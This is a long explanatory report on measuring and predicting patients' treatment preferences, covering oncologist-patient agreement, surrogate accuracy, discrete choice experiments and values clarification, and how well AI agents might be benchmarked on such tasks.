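A Dutch study from September 2026, *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* (Graus, Broekman and colleagues), paired patients with their own oncologists but recorded the oncologists' advice, not their predictions. The patients had metastatic pancreatic cancer and were studied at ten hospitals between March 2023 and March 2025. Most had three options: FOLFIRINOX, an intensive combination of chemotherapy drugs; NABGEM, a combination of nab-paclitaxel and gemcitabine that is generally easier to tolerate; and best supportive care, which relieves symptoms without treating the cancer. Just under a third could choose only between NABGEM and supportive care.

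Oncologists recorded their advice after the first consultation. Patients could then use an online decision aid at home, usually during a reflection period of a few days, and state which treatment they preferred. Of the 227 patients who received the decision aid, 135 used the online part, and Graus and colleagues could compare the patient's preference with the oncologist's advice for 59.

| Patient preferred | Patients | Oncologist advised something else | Agreement |
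|---|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX | 27 | 2 (7%) | 93% |
| NABGEM | 22 | 11 (50%) | 50% |
| Supportive care only | 10 | 9 (90%) | 10% |
| All | 59 | 22 (37%) | 63% |

Patients and oncologists agreed in 63 percent of cases, while advising FOLFIRINOX for everyone would have matched the preferences of 46 percent. Overall agreement is this high because FOLFIRINOX was the most common preference and oncologists nearly always agreed with it. Weighting the three preference groups equally lowers agreement to about 51 percent (the average of 93, 50 and 10 percent), and advising the same treatment for everyone would then score 33 percent.

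Among the ten patients who preferred supportive care, oncologists had advised FOLFIRINOX for five, NABGEM for four and supportive care for one. Because there were only ten patients, Graus and colleagues give a wide range for the rate of disagreement, from 70 to 100 percent. The final decision matched the stated preference of 91 percent of patients who wanted FOLFIRINOX, 57 percent of those who wanted NABGEM and 44 percent of those who wanted supportive care. An AI model trained on the treatment records would therefore be learning from data in which more than half of the patients who had said they preferred no chemotherapy were recorded as having it.

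Graus and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about concluding that oncologists overestimate how much chemotherapy patients want. Some oncologists may have reported what they would advise if the patient wanted active treatment. Oncologists also gave their advice at an earlier visit, before the patient had used the online aid and had time to think, and the study can't show whether patients changed their minds in between. Patients who were clearly suited only to supportive care were also unlikely to receive the decision aid. In many of those missing cases, the oncologist would have advised supportive care and the patient might have agreed, so the 90 percent figure is probably too high for pancreatic cancer patients in general.

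The procedure may also have raised agreement about FOLFIRINOX. Oncologists marked on a printed handout which treatments each patient was eligible for, so the patients who later preferred FOLFIRINOX were mostly those their oncologists already considered fit for it.

The oncologists' advice seems to have depended more on prognosis than on any judgment of what the patient wanted. The odds that they would favor supportive care over FOLFIRINOX were about 12 times as high for patients they expected to live three months or less, although this estimate was very uncertain (from 2 to 66 times). The patient's age, sex, fitness and symptoms had no clear effect. An oncologist may therefore have advised chemotherapy because the patient was likely to live long enough to benefit, without judging whether she wanted it.

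### What clinicians would choose for themselves

A doctor who doesn't know what a patient wants may ask, "What would I do in this situation?" *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* warns against this question because the patient may value the risks and benefits differently. In *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 studies that compared patients' preferences with physicians' own. The differences show the errors a physician would make by assuming that patients share physicians' preferences, but they are not misreadings in themselves.

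Patients often accepted more toxicity than physicians would. In the studies that ranked treatment features, the two groups ranked 38 side effects differently, and physicians ranked 25 of them higher. In the Dutch and Taiwanese results, by contrast, doctors seemed to favor treatment more than patients did. But the direction of the difference also varied between studies in the review, and even between questions in the same study.

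| Trade-off | Physicians | Patients | More willing to accept the harsher treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer: six months of chemotherapy is worthwhile for one more month of life | 18% | 42% | Patients |
| Breast cancer: the same chemotherapy is worthwhile for six more months | 86% | 79% | Physicians |
| Melanoma: 16 weeks of life with moderate side effects is better than 8 weeks with mild ones | 83% | 56% | Physicians |
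| Endometrial cancer: gain in five-year survival needed to choose chemoradiotherapy over radiotherapy alone | 5% | 10% | Physicians |
| Rectal cancer: share of remaining life they would give up to avoid major surgery that leaves a permanent stoma | 14% | 34% | Physicians |

The breast cancer answers suggest one reason for the variation. Many patients would take chemotherapy for almost any gain, while others would refuse it even for a substantial one. Physicians' answers depended more on the size of the gain, so neither group was consistently more in favor of chemotherapy.

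Zhang and colleagues conclude that patients place more weight on health benefits than physicians do, but the evidence is thin because patients ranked only 11 of the 20 benefits on which the groups differed higher than physicians did. Direct comparisons are also scarce for some cancers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, found 18 discrete choice experiments, only three of which surveyed both patients and physicians. When the two groups come from different studies, a gap between their preferences may reflect differences in the questions asked or the countries surveyed.

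An AI model trained on physicians' choices could learn physicians' preferences along with their medical knowledge. The right correction would depend on the disease, the size of the benefit and the patient, so developers couldn't fix the problem by shifting every recommendation toward more or less treatment.

### How well relatives predict

When a patient can't make a decision, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, a relative or other person who decides on the patient's behalf. In the United States, surrogates are supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers can test whether surrogates know what that choice would be while the patient is still able to answer. They describe a situation, such as a coma after a stroke, ask the patient whether she would want doctors to restart her heart, and separately ask the surrogate to predict her answer. Each prediction is about one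 patient, so these studies measure misreading more directly than most studies of clinicians do.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The studies described 151 situations and collected 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68 percent of the time. More than 90 percent of the situations involved treatment that the patient would need to stay alive, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate surrogates are in everyday decisions.

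In these studies, surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives whom the law would have assigned. Whether surrogates had discussed treatment preferences with the patient made no difference either. Shalowitz and colleagues also cite several studies in which physicians were less accurate than surrogates.

Relatives' knowledge of the patient may add less than the 68 percent figure suggests. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that used no information about the patient beyond her medical situation. Based on surveys of the American public, it predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment unless they had almost no chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the situations where it could be compared with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. Shalowitz and colleagues think both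 figures are above 68 percent because these situations were easier to judge.

Jabbarian and colleagues found that patients' own answers change from one month to the next, so surrogates could not have scored 100 percent.

#### Relatives of people with dementia

Most people with dementia can still explain their wishes in the early stages, so their families have time to prepare. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano et al., 2024) reviewed 34 articles, most of which measured how well relatives predicted preferences or values. Accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71 percent. About half of the results were between 64 and 75 percent, so a typical family did about as well as the families in the earlier review.

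The 100 percent comes from a 2009 study by Volandes of 14 pairs of patients and relatives. All eight relatives who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly predicted which of three kinds of care the patient in their pair would want. Of the relatives who only heard a description, a third were right. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that some errors come from failing to imagine the illness rather than from not knowing the patient.

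Some of the lowest results come from strict scoring. Harrison Dening, King and colleagues (2016), in *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, interviewed 60 people with early dementia in England and a relative or friend of each. They asked about antibiotics, resuscitation and tube feeding in three situations: the person's current health, a severe stroke with coma, and advanced cancer. Agreement averaged 39 percent across the nine questions, ranging from 20 to 71 percent, and was below chance on three of them.

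For these percentages, Harrison Dening and colleagues probably counted a match only when both people chose the same point on a five-point scale, so "definitely" and "probably" did not match. The figures can't be agreement about whether the person wanted the treatment. In current health, 59 of the 60 people with dementia wanted antibiotics, and 56 of 59 carers predicted that they would, so at least 93 percent of the pairs must have agreed, yet the published figure is 71 percent. Comparing an agent's yes-or-no predictions with the 39 percent would therefore make the agent look far better than it was.

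The English study also shows that carers' predictions can match patients' preferences across a group but often be wrong for individuals. For tube feeding in advanced cancer, 37 percent of people with dementia wanted the treatment, and 37 percent of carers predicted that the person they cared for would want it. Agreement within pairs was only 39 percent, with a kappa of 0.20. The quality of the relationship and the carer's distress or burden made no difference to how well carers predicted.

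Relatives seem to know what a person values better than they know how much it matters. Clayton and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Whitlatch of 267 pairs, in which relatives could generally tell which values were important to the person with dementia but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. In a 2019 study by Miller of 228 pairs, three-quarters of relatives understood the person's values well, and the rest underestimated them. Relatives in that study gave too little weight to who provides the care, not being a burden and taking part in social activities. An agent that asked a daughter what her father valued might learn the right values but give them the wrong weights, and the choice of treatment depends on those weights when his goals conflict.

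#### Whether talking beforehand helps

The evidence on prior discussion is less discouraging in dementia than in Shalowitz and colleagues' summary. Five articles in Clayton and colleagues' review found that relatives predicted better if they had talked with the patient about care or taken other steps to plan for it. In the largest of these with a reported effect, Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.9 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the relative. Families who talk may differ from other families in other ways, so the conversation may not be the cause. In another of the five studies, however, the researchers had some relatives listen to the patient discuss her values with a member of the study team, and those relatives predicted better than the others.

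Two studies by Moorman, each with 2,750 pairs, found no clear benefit from discussion. In the first, discussion reduced the share of relatives who were unsure but not the share who were wrong. If the share who were wrong stayed the same, more relatives must have been right, so the result depends partly on how researchers score uncertainty.

The content of a conversation probably matters too. A patient who says she would never want to "live on machines" has not said whether she would accept a ventilator for three days to survive pneumonia. An agent that searched her messages for such remarks would have the same difficulty inferring her choice.

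### Which figures an agent should have to beat

Results from clinicians and relatives are a fair benchmark for an AI agent only if the agent does the same task. The table pairs tasks an agent might perform with the closest human result.

| Agent's task | Closest human result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a patient who can't answer would want life-sustaining treatment | Relatives, 68% right (Shalowitz and colleagues) | Hypothetical situations; a simple rule did as well on the easier ones |
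| Predict whether a seriously ill patient wants life-extending care | Physicians, 45% right, 30% wrong, 25% unsure (de Rooij and colleagues) | Patients may not have known their chances |
| Predict whether a patient wants to hear the prognosis | Physicians, 55% right (van der Velden and colleagues) | Always guessing "yes" scored 69% |
| Recommend one of several cancer treatments | Oncologists, 63% agreement, or 51% with preference groups weighted equally (Graus and colleagues) | Advice at an earlier visit, not a prediction |
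| Estimate what a group of patients values, as a starting point | HIV specialists, nearly the same ranking as patients (Mühlbacher and colleagues) | Averages only; few features |
| Estimate how much each goal matters to one person | Relatives in dementia, three-quarters with a good understanding (Clayton and colleagues) | Values about daily care more than treatment |
| Choose a clinician, renew a prescription or make a referral | None | No study here tested these predictions |

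The breast cancer percentages don't belong in the table because they can't be converted into a rate of correct predictions. Physicians' own preferences don't belong there either, because the physicians weren't trying to predict anything.

Even for the same task, a difference in scores means little if the patients or questions weren't the same. Relatives' accuracy rose from 68 to 78 percent when Shalowitz and colleagues looked only at easier situations, so an agent that scored 75 percent on a new set of questions could be more or less accurate than relatives. It would also have to be more accurate than always guessing the most common answer in that set, and reasonably accurate for patients with unusual preferences. An agent that copied the Dutch oncologists would match their 63 percent accuracy but misread nine of the ten patients who wanted supportive care.

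For bookings, refills and referrals, developers would have to measure how accurately doctors predict patients' choices themselves. They could give the agent and the patient's own doctor the same record, have each predict what the patient would choose, and then explain the options to the patient and ask which one they want. Doctors should also predict again using everything they know about the patient, because in practice they aren't limited to the record.

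## Asking patients directly

Susan's doctor might have learned that she dreaded surgery by asking how much she wanted to avoid an operation, a question that takes a few seconds. Other methods of asking patients directly take up to half an hour, because many decisions depend on how much of one benefit a patient would give up for another, and few people can put a number on that without help.

### Ratings and rankings

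The quickest method is to have patients rate each goal or side effect separately. The scores are enough to start a conversation, or to warn a doctor or agent that an option conflicts with something a patient cares about. They help less when two goals conflict, since patients can give both the top score.

Ranking makes a patient put her goals in order, so it suits a short list when someone needs to know which goal to protect first. It doesn't show how much more one goal matters than another. A patient who ranks survival above comfort may value them almost equally, or may accept nearly any discomfort to survive. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) notes that people rank the top and bottom of a long list well but the middle less reliably. Best–worst scaling avoids this problem by showing a few items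 at a time and asking only for the most and least important.

Patients can show how much more one goal matters to them than another by dividing a fixed number of points among their goals. Giving more points to one goal leaves fewer for the others. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials of such methods, including a series of experiments in which adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Participants who allocated points were more likely to choose the operation that fitted their stated values than participants who did no exercise. Neither rating scales alone nor listing pros and cons made a difference to this.

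### Thresholds, years and gambles

In a threshold question, the interviewer changes one feature of an option until the patient changes her mind. Suppose she would take a drug that causes severe fatigue in 20 percent of patients. The interviewer asks again at 30 percent, then 40, then 50. If she accepts at 40 but refuses at 50, the highest risk she will accept lies between 40 and 50 percent. The method takes a few minutes and gives an estimate for the individual patient, so it works well when a decision depends on a single trade-off. It does not measure how much she values the features that stayed fixed, and the starting figure can influence where she stops.

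In a time trade-off, the patient says how many years of life she would give up to avoid living with a health problem. If 8 years in full health seem as good to her as 10 years with the problem, living with the problem has a value of 0.8 on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. Rectal cancer patients who were asked a question of this sort would have given up about a third of their remaining life to avoid a permanent stoma.

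The standard gamble replaces lost years with a risk of immediate death. The patient chooses between living with the problem for the rest of her life and taking an imaginary treatment that will either cure her or kill her. If she would accept at most a 5 percent risk of death, the value of living with the problem is 0.95. She might have given it 0.8 in the time trade-off, because her answer to the gamble also depends on how she feels about taking risks. A single calculation shouldn't mix values from the two methods.

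Both methods are useful for a formal decision analysis, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The gamble fits best when the real decision carries a risk of death, as major surgery does. Either method would take far too much effort for choosing a clinician or renewing a prescription.

### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, patients choose between treatments, and researchers use the choices to work out how much weight patients give each feature, so patients never have to state a trade-off. In *Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects*, Bullen, Ryan and colleagues (2024) gave 105 British women with breast cancer six such choices each. Each time, the women could choose one of two treatments or no treatment. The treatments were described by their side effects, the risk of an urgent hospital stay and the chance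 of being alive after one and five years.

The usual model gives each option a utility, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights:

U = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

For two options, the probability that the patient chooses A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(U_B − U_A))

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50 percent. It rises toward 100 percent as A pulls ahead.

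A hypothetical patient with advanced cancer is choosing between two treatments. Treatment A offers 12 months of survival with a 60 percent risk of severe fatigue, and treatment B offers 9 months with a 20 percent risk. She gives each month of survival a weight of 0.30 and each percentage point of fatigue risk a weight of −0.04.

U_A = (0.30 × 12) − (0.04 × 60) = 1.2

U_B = (0.30 × 9) − (0.04 × 20) = 1.9

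P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.7)) = 0.33

The model predicts that she will probably choose B. If survival mattered twice as much to her, with a weight of 0.60, the utilities would be 4.8 for A and 4.6 for B, and the probability of choosing A would rise to 55 percent. An agent that knew she cared about both survival and fatigue, but had the weight on survival wrong by a factor of two, would recommend the wrong treatment.

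The ratio of the weights explains the reversal. With the original weights, one percentage point of fatigue risk offsets 0.04 / 0.30, or about 0.13 months. Treatment A adds 40 points of risk, so she would want about 5.3 extra months, but A offers only three. With the weight on each month doubled, she would want about 2.7, so three is enough.

The larger the weights are overall, the more consistently a person chooses. Doubling both weights leaves her trade-offs unchanged but lowers the probability that she chooses A from 33 to 20 percent. Anyone comparing two patients should therefore compare the ratios of their weights.

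Bullen and colleagues used the same kind of model with more features. On average, the women would have given up 12 percentage points in their chance of surviving a year to avoid moderately severe hand–foot syndrome (a painful skin problem) and about 6 points to avoid diarrhea of the same grade. But 32 percent chose the longest survival every time. Some may have valued survival above all, while others may have chosen this way to make a tiring questionnaire easier. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart because their answers look the same.

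### From a group's weights to one patient's

Six choices are too few to estimate one woman's preference weights in a model with ten features and side-effect levels, so Bullen and colleagues pooled everyone's answers. Pooling is normal in discrete choice experiments, which are a good way to learn what a group of patients values or to forecast demand for a service that doesn't exist yet. But an individual may differ greatly from the average.

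One partial remedy is to look for groups that weigh treatment outcomes differently. Fifer, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Alignment of preferences in the treatment of multiple myeloma*, analyzed ten choices each from Australians with this blood cancer and from carers, doctors and nurses. Their model sorted respondents into two classes, of 61 and 39 percent. Compared with avoiding severe side effects, survival weighed about twice as much in the larger class. A patient's own answers can indicate which class she probably belongs to, which is a better starting point than the average of both.

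Adaptive conjoint analysis is designed to measure an individual patient's preferences. A computer uses each answer to choose the next question, favoring pairs of options that she should find hard to choose between, because those answers are more informative. She usually rates how strongly she prefers one option instead of just picking it. At the end, she can see which features mattered most in her choices. The method suits decisions that involve trade-offs among several features and patients who have time to answer questions on a screen.

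Yılmaz and colleagues tested two exercises for clarifying values with 282 Dutch people who had had cancers other than lung cancer. Participants imagined having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy, with roughly equal chances of survival. One group compared 12 pairs of treatments in an adaptive task, another ranked six treatment features, and a third did neither. The groups felt equally clear about their values and equally torn about the decision. But participants who did the adaptive task were more likely than those who did no exercise to prefer the treatment that fitted the feature most important to them.

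That last result calls for caution because the researchers added the measure after collecting the data, and they identified the most important feature from the adaptive task in one group but from a ranking in the others. Some of the difference may therefore reflect better measurement of values, which would itself be useful to an agent, rather than better decisions.

### Whether people do what they say they would choose

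Researchers can test a discrete choice experiment by using it to predict whether each participant will take up a real service, then checking what the participant did. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled six studies of this kind. The predictions were right for 88 percent of the people who took up the service (95% confidence interval 81 to 92) but for only 34 percent of those who declined it (23 to 46). Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 61 percent, while making the same prediction for everyone would score 50 percent. Of the 844 individual predictions, 75 percent were right, but predicting "yes" every time would have done just as well because 76 percent of people took up the service.

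Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, repeated the exercise with ten studies and got better results. The predictions were correct for 89 percent of people who took up the service (77 to 95) and 52 percent of those who declined (32 to 72). The paper also gives the counts behind each set of predictions, so readers can compare each set with always guessing the most common answer.

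| Real choice | People | Predictions right | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination, Netherlands (2019) | 418 | 94% | 63% |
| Flu vaccination, Netherlands (2020) | 377 | 87% | 65% |
| Bowel cancer screening, Netherlands (2019) | 406 | 97% | 92% |
| Bowel cancer screening, Netherlands (2022) | 568 | 90% | 92% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns | 247 | 80% | 84% |
| Chlamydia screening | 111 | 81% | 96% |
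| Heart health check at a pharmacy | 133 | 43% | 71% |
| Preventive treatment for latent tuberculosis | 204 | 83% | 75% |
| Breathing machine for sleep apnea | 138 | 64% | 59% |
| Mouth appliance for sleep apnea | 138 | 62% | 56% |
| Lifestyle program for type 2 diabetes | 54 | 74% | 76% |
| Brief counseling about alcohol | 162 | 55% | 73% |

The experiments' predictions were more accurate than guessing the most common answer in only six of the twelve rows, and most of the gain comes from the first three. In the other nine rows together, the predictions were right 76 percent of the time, and guessing the most common answer was right 80 percent of the time. This comparison is a little too strict for forecasts about a new service, since nobody knows the most common answer in advance, though an agent usually would know it for an established treatment.

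The first three rows come from a Dutch team led by Esther de Bekker-Grob. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019) used six experiments to find out how complex a model has to be to predict real choices. According to *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), a summary from the health economics research society ISPOR, the predictions worked if the model allowed for differences in what people value and in how consistently they choose. Sex, skill with numbers, decision-making style, attitude toward the vaccine or test, and previous experience with it explained part of these differences. People who had a flu shot last year are likely to have one this year, so some of the model's accuracy may come from past behavior and general attitudes rather than from the trade-offs in the survey. A similar model did much worse in the 2022 study of bowel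 cancer screening, where it identified only 3 of the 48 people who declined.

Treatment is harder to predict than prevention. The treatment results, in the last four rows, range from 55 to 74 percent, but they depend on which predictions reviewers include. Quaife and colleagues reported 78 and 73 percent for the French sleep apnea study, but they included about 50 predictions for each device, while Zhang, Ho and colleagues included 138. In two of the other studies that Quaife and colleagues pooled, researchers checked the real choices of only about a quarter of the participants, who may have been unusually cooperative.

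Some predictions based on stated preferences fail because the model leaves out features that affect patients' choices. In a Dutch study of where patients have breast cancer surgery, a model based on stated preferences predicted that 58.5 percent would go to a hospital known for high-quality care. Only 21.7 percent did, and most chose one close to home. An agent that used those stated preferences to book appointments would have sent many patients farther than they wanted to go.

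But a survey can record a patient's values correctly and still fail to predict her choice. Zhang, Ho and colleagues mention a planned experiment on prostate cancer that researchers abandoned at the testing stage because they could not ignore the influence of doctors and partners on patients' choices. When a patient follows a doctor's advice against her own preference, as some of the Dutch pancreatic cancer patients may have done, her survey answer may still be the better record of what she wanted. Other patients change their minds when the decision is real, or don't follow through on an intention. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by comparing survey answers with choices unless someone also asks the patients afterwards.

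### What values clarification exercises achieve

A values clarification exercise is the part of a decision aid that helps patients weigh what matters to them. It can use any of the methods above, a worksheet of pros and cons, or a conversation. Unlike a survey, which is designed to inform someone else, the exercise is meant to help the patient decide, but an agent could use the answers for both purposes.

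Witteman and colleagues found 33 articles describing randomized trials of 43 exercises. Across the 11 trials that reported how often choices conflicted with stated values, the exercises reduced such conflicts by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), or about one fewer mismatched choice for every 25 people who completed an exercise. Across 14 trials, the exercises also reduced decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how uncertain and unsupported people feel about a decision, by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect.

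The best results came from multicriteria decision analysis, in which the patient rates how much each feature matters and a formula shows her how well each option fits her ratings. Witteman and colleagues point out that this advantage may be partly circular, because people who have just seen which option matches their ratings can easily choose it, and the trial then counts the choice as a match. The exercise would appear just as successful if patients rated the features carelessly. Forcing patients to make trade-offs had no clear effect across the trials, despite the encouraging result for allocating points.

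About half of the 43 trials involved people facing a real decision, and most of the rest used imagined ones. Many trials didn't measure knowledge, so some participants whose choices better matched their values may have misunderstood their options. An earlier review, *Clarifying values* (2013), found no single best way to design an exercise, and the newer trials only partly change that conclusion.

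### Choice tasks for individual patients

Researchers have often tested these methods on knee arthritis because patients can choose between surgery and several other treatments. Witteman and colleagues list a trial with 208 patients in which adaptive conjoint analysis reduced decisional conflict but required more mental effort. In another trial, with 87 older people with knee pain, it made participants more confident and better prepared to make a decision with a doctor.

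Dowsey, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Using discrete choice experiments as a decision aid in total knee arthroplasty*, designed a trial of a discrete choice experiment for 132 patients in Melbourne awaiting a knee replacement. Each patient in the intervention group chooses six times between possible results of surgery, which differ in pain by day and by night, walking, bending and climbing stairs, and the risks of a second operation and of other complications. The researchers took the risk figures from the hospital's records. After each choice, the patient says whether they would still have the operation if they expected that result.

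The trial's main aim is to give patients realistic expectations, because between 15 and 30 percent are dissatisfied after a knee replacement. Patients complete the survey after consenting to surgery, and the main outcomes are pain, function and satisfaction a year later. The trial therefore tests whether choice tasks prepare people for an operation, and it would provide little evidence on whether the tasks help with the decision to have one.

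An online aid for knee and hip arthritis used multicriteria decision analysis. *The development and utility of a multicriteria patient decision aid* reports that 38 percent of the 180 people who completed the aid's longer version said it had changed their mind. These were volunteers and there was no comparison group, so the figure can't show whether they changed their minds for the better. But it suggests that an agent should not treat a preference stated before such an exercise as final.

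Swedish researchers used a discrete choice experiment to prepare for more personal treatment decisions in rheumatoid arthritis. *Physical function and severe side effects matter most to patients with RA* describes 182 patients who each answered 11 questions. One group of patients cared most about avoiding severe side effects, and the other about physical function. The study did not test whether using these patterns in a clinic improves treatment.

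### How the questions shape the answers

Asking patients about their values can change those values. Witteman and colleagues describe a 2013 trial by Pignone and colleagues with men considering screening for prostate cancer. Slightly fewer men named the chance of dying as the most important feature after a discrete choice experiment, while more did after rating and ranking. Neither exercise changed how many intended to be screened. Many patients have never had to weigh such things and may form a view while answering, so an agent should be wary of a value that appears with only one method. If the agent asks in two ways and shows the patient any contradiction, the patient can resolve it.

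Wording also affects patients' answers, since "65 of 100 people are alive after a year" sounds more hopeful than "35 of 100 have died". Bullen and colleagues showed both figures in one diagram to reduce this effect. The diagram also solved a problem seen in early tests, where women took an urgent hospital stay as a sign that they might die and so counted the risk of death twice.

Long questionnaires tire people and encourage shortcuts. The myeloma survey took a median of 23 minutes, and participants, who included doctors and nurses, rated its ease at 7.3 out of 10. That rating may leave out people who found the survey too hard to finish. Bullen and colleagues divided 12 choices between two groups of women to reduce the work for each, added a practice question and varied the order. Splitting the questions works for estimating a group's weights, but it provides even less information about each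 woman. An adaptive task or a short threshold question is a better way to save time with an individual.

Patients who have difficulty with reading or numbers can appear to have unusual values. A patient who doesn't understand percentages may ignore the risk of fatigue, and a model will infer that fatigue doesn't bother her. Plain descriptions, pictures of 100 people and a practice question with an obvious answer can reveal the problem. Testing the wording on patients also helps. When Dowsey and colleagues interviewed patients about their draft questions, many were answering about their current knee instead of the knee they might have after surgery, so the researchers rewrote the questions. The right amount of help may also vary with age. In the lung cancer experiment, older participants felt clearer about their values with a ranking exercise than with no exercise, while younger participants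 felt clearer without it.

No list of features is complete. Bullen and colleagues chose theirs from interviews with patients, earlier studies and statements by patient groups, but had to leave some out to keep the choices manageable. A woman whose main concern was to keep working could express it only indirectly, through her choices about fatigue or nausea. Researchers need a fixed list to compare people, but an agent helping one patient can ask her what is missing before it calculates anything.

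### Conversations, with people and with language models

Open discussion lets patients raise concerns that a prepared list might leave out, but it did not produce strong results in the trials that Witteman and colleagues reviewed. The best results came from a trial with 894 women who had heavy periods. Those interviewed about their preferences used less invasive treatment and were more satisfied, whereas information alone did not affect treatment choices. In a trial with 99 patients with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, discussion improved communication about future care but increased distress. In a third trial, older women discussed life-sustaining treatment with the person who might one day decide for them. Whether this helped depended on whether the researchers measured agreement with kappa or the agreement rate.

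Language models could make such conversations cheap and unhurried, but this approach has much less evidence behind it than questionnaires do. A team at the National University of Singapore (NUS) is developing a version of the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, a proposed AI model that predicts a patient's treatment preferences from data about that patient. The NUS version presents a series of scenarios, infers from the answers how priorities such as comfort and independence change between them, and suggests a choice for a new situation along with the values behind it. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 percent agreement between an early prototype and its participants. It does not give the number of participants (13 out of 15 would produce the same percentage) or a baseline, and it does not indicate whether the participants were patients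 facing a decision.

An agent also has to draw the right conclusions from what a patient tells it. Grover, Krebs and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the science of qualitative patient preference assessment using large language models*, had a language model identify the main themes in transcripts of focus groups about patients' preferences. Its themes overlapped moderately with those human researchers had found, with median scores between 0.46 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the least successful instructions, the model also invented findings. The model, built on Llama 3.1, is much less capable than current ones, and finding themes across a group is a different task from understanding one person. Still, the invented findings are a reason for an agent to read its summary of a patient's values back to her and let her correct it before acting on it.

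## Inferring values from what patients do

An agent that already books a patient's appointments and orders her medicines can observe her behavior without taking up her time with questions. But people with quite different values often behave the same way, and money, transport and a doctor's advice also affect what a patient does. The agent could skip most of the questions only if her behavior reliably reflected her values.

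### What an agent can see

The table lists behaviors that an agent might observe, a value it might infer from each, and some other explanations for the behavior. These explanations are ordinary possibilities, not findings about how often each one occurs.

| Behavior | What an agent might infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment choice | She wanted what that treatment offers | The doctor advised it, the insurer covered nothing else, or she misunderstood the benefit |
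| Refusal of treatment | She is averse to the treatment | Cost, bad timing, or a fear that a clear explanation would have eased |
| Missed refill | She dislikes the side effects | Price, transport, forgetting, leftover tablets, or a purchase at another pharmacy |
| Kept appointments | She is committed to treatment | A flexible job, a relative who drives her, or a fee for missed visits |
| Purchases | She prefers to treat herself | She was shopping for someone else, or couldn't get an appointment |
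| Searches | She is considering a treatment | A news story, a friend's illness, or curiosity |
| Messages | She holds the view she expressed | She was joking, upset, or telling the reader what he wanted to hear |
| Wearable data showing little activity | She cares little about fitness | Pain, an injury, or a watch left on its charger |

Some of this behavior is better evidence of a patient's values than the rest. A refusal, for example, may reveal more than an acceptance, because a patient can go along with her doctor without holding a strong view, while refusing takes some effort. Susan accepted her mastectomy, so that decision may reveal less about her values than a refusal would have.

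### What a missed refill is worth

An invented example shows how little a single event can establish. Suppose 30 percent of patients on a drug dislike its side effects enough to want to stop. These patients miss a given refill with probability 0.6, and the others miss it with probability 0.3. Of 100 patients, 30 dislike the side effects and 18 of them miss the refill. The other 70 don't mind the side effects, but 21 of them miss it anyway. The probability that a patient who missed a refill dislikes the side effects is therefore:

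P(dislikes, given a missed refill) = 18 / (18 + 21) = 0.46

The missed refill raises the probability that she dislikes the drug from 0.30 to 0.46, so an agent that concluded that she dislikes it would still be more likely to be wrong than right.

Suppose the pharmacy is expensive and hard to reach, so patients who don't mind the side effects miss half their refills. Then 35 of the 70 miss this one, and the probability that a patient who missed it dislikes the side effects is 18 / (18 + 35), or 0.34. The agent has learned almost nothing from the missed refill. If it had kept using 0.3 as the rate at which patients who don't mind the side effects miss refills, because that was the rate in a richer neighborhood, it would have overestimated how many patients disliked the drug. The error would have affected people who couldn't afford their refills.

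Waiting for more missed refills helps only if the other causes are temporary. If each month is independent of the last, three missed refills in a row would raise the probability that the patient minds the side effects to 0.77 under the original figures. But money and transport problems tend to last. Suppose 40 percent of the patients who don't mind the side effects have such a problem and miss 60 percent of their refills, while the rest miss 10 percent. This group's average is still 30 percent, so one missed refill still gives a probability of 0.46. Three in a row give only 0.52, and further missed refills can't raise it above that, because patients with a lasting problem miss refills exactly as often as patients who mind the side effects.

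Asking patients who miss a refill whether they dislike the side effects can help separate the two groups. If 80 percent of those who dislike them would say yes, and 10 percent of the others would too, a "yes" would raise the probability that a patient dislikes the side effects from 0.46 to 0.87, and a "no" would lower it to 0.16.

### From conduct to weights

The agent can use the same logic to estimate how much each goal matters to a patient, but it has more possibilities to compare. It lists the options the patient had and assumes a rule for how people choose. For each possible set of weights on the goals, it calculates how probable the patient's actual choices would have been. It then favors the weights that make those choices most probable.

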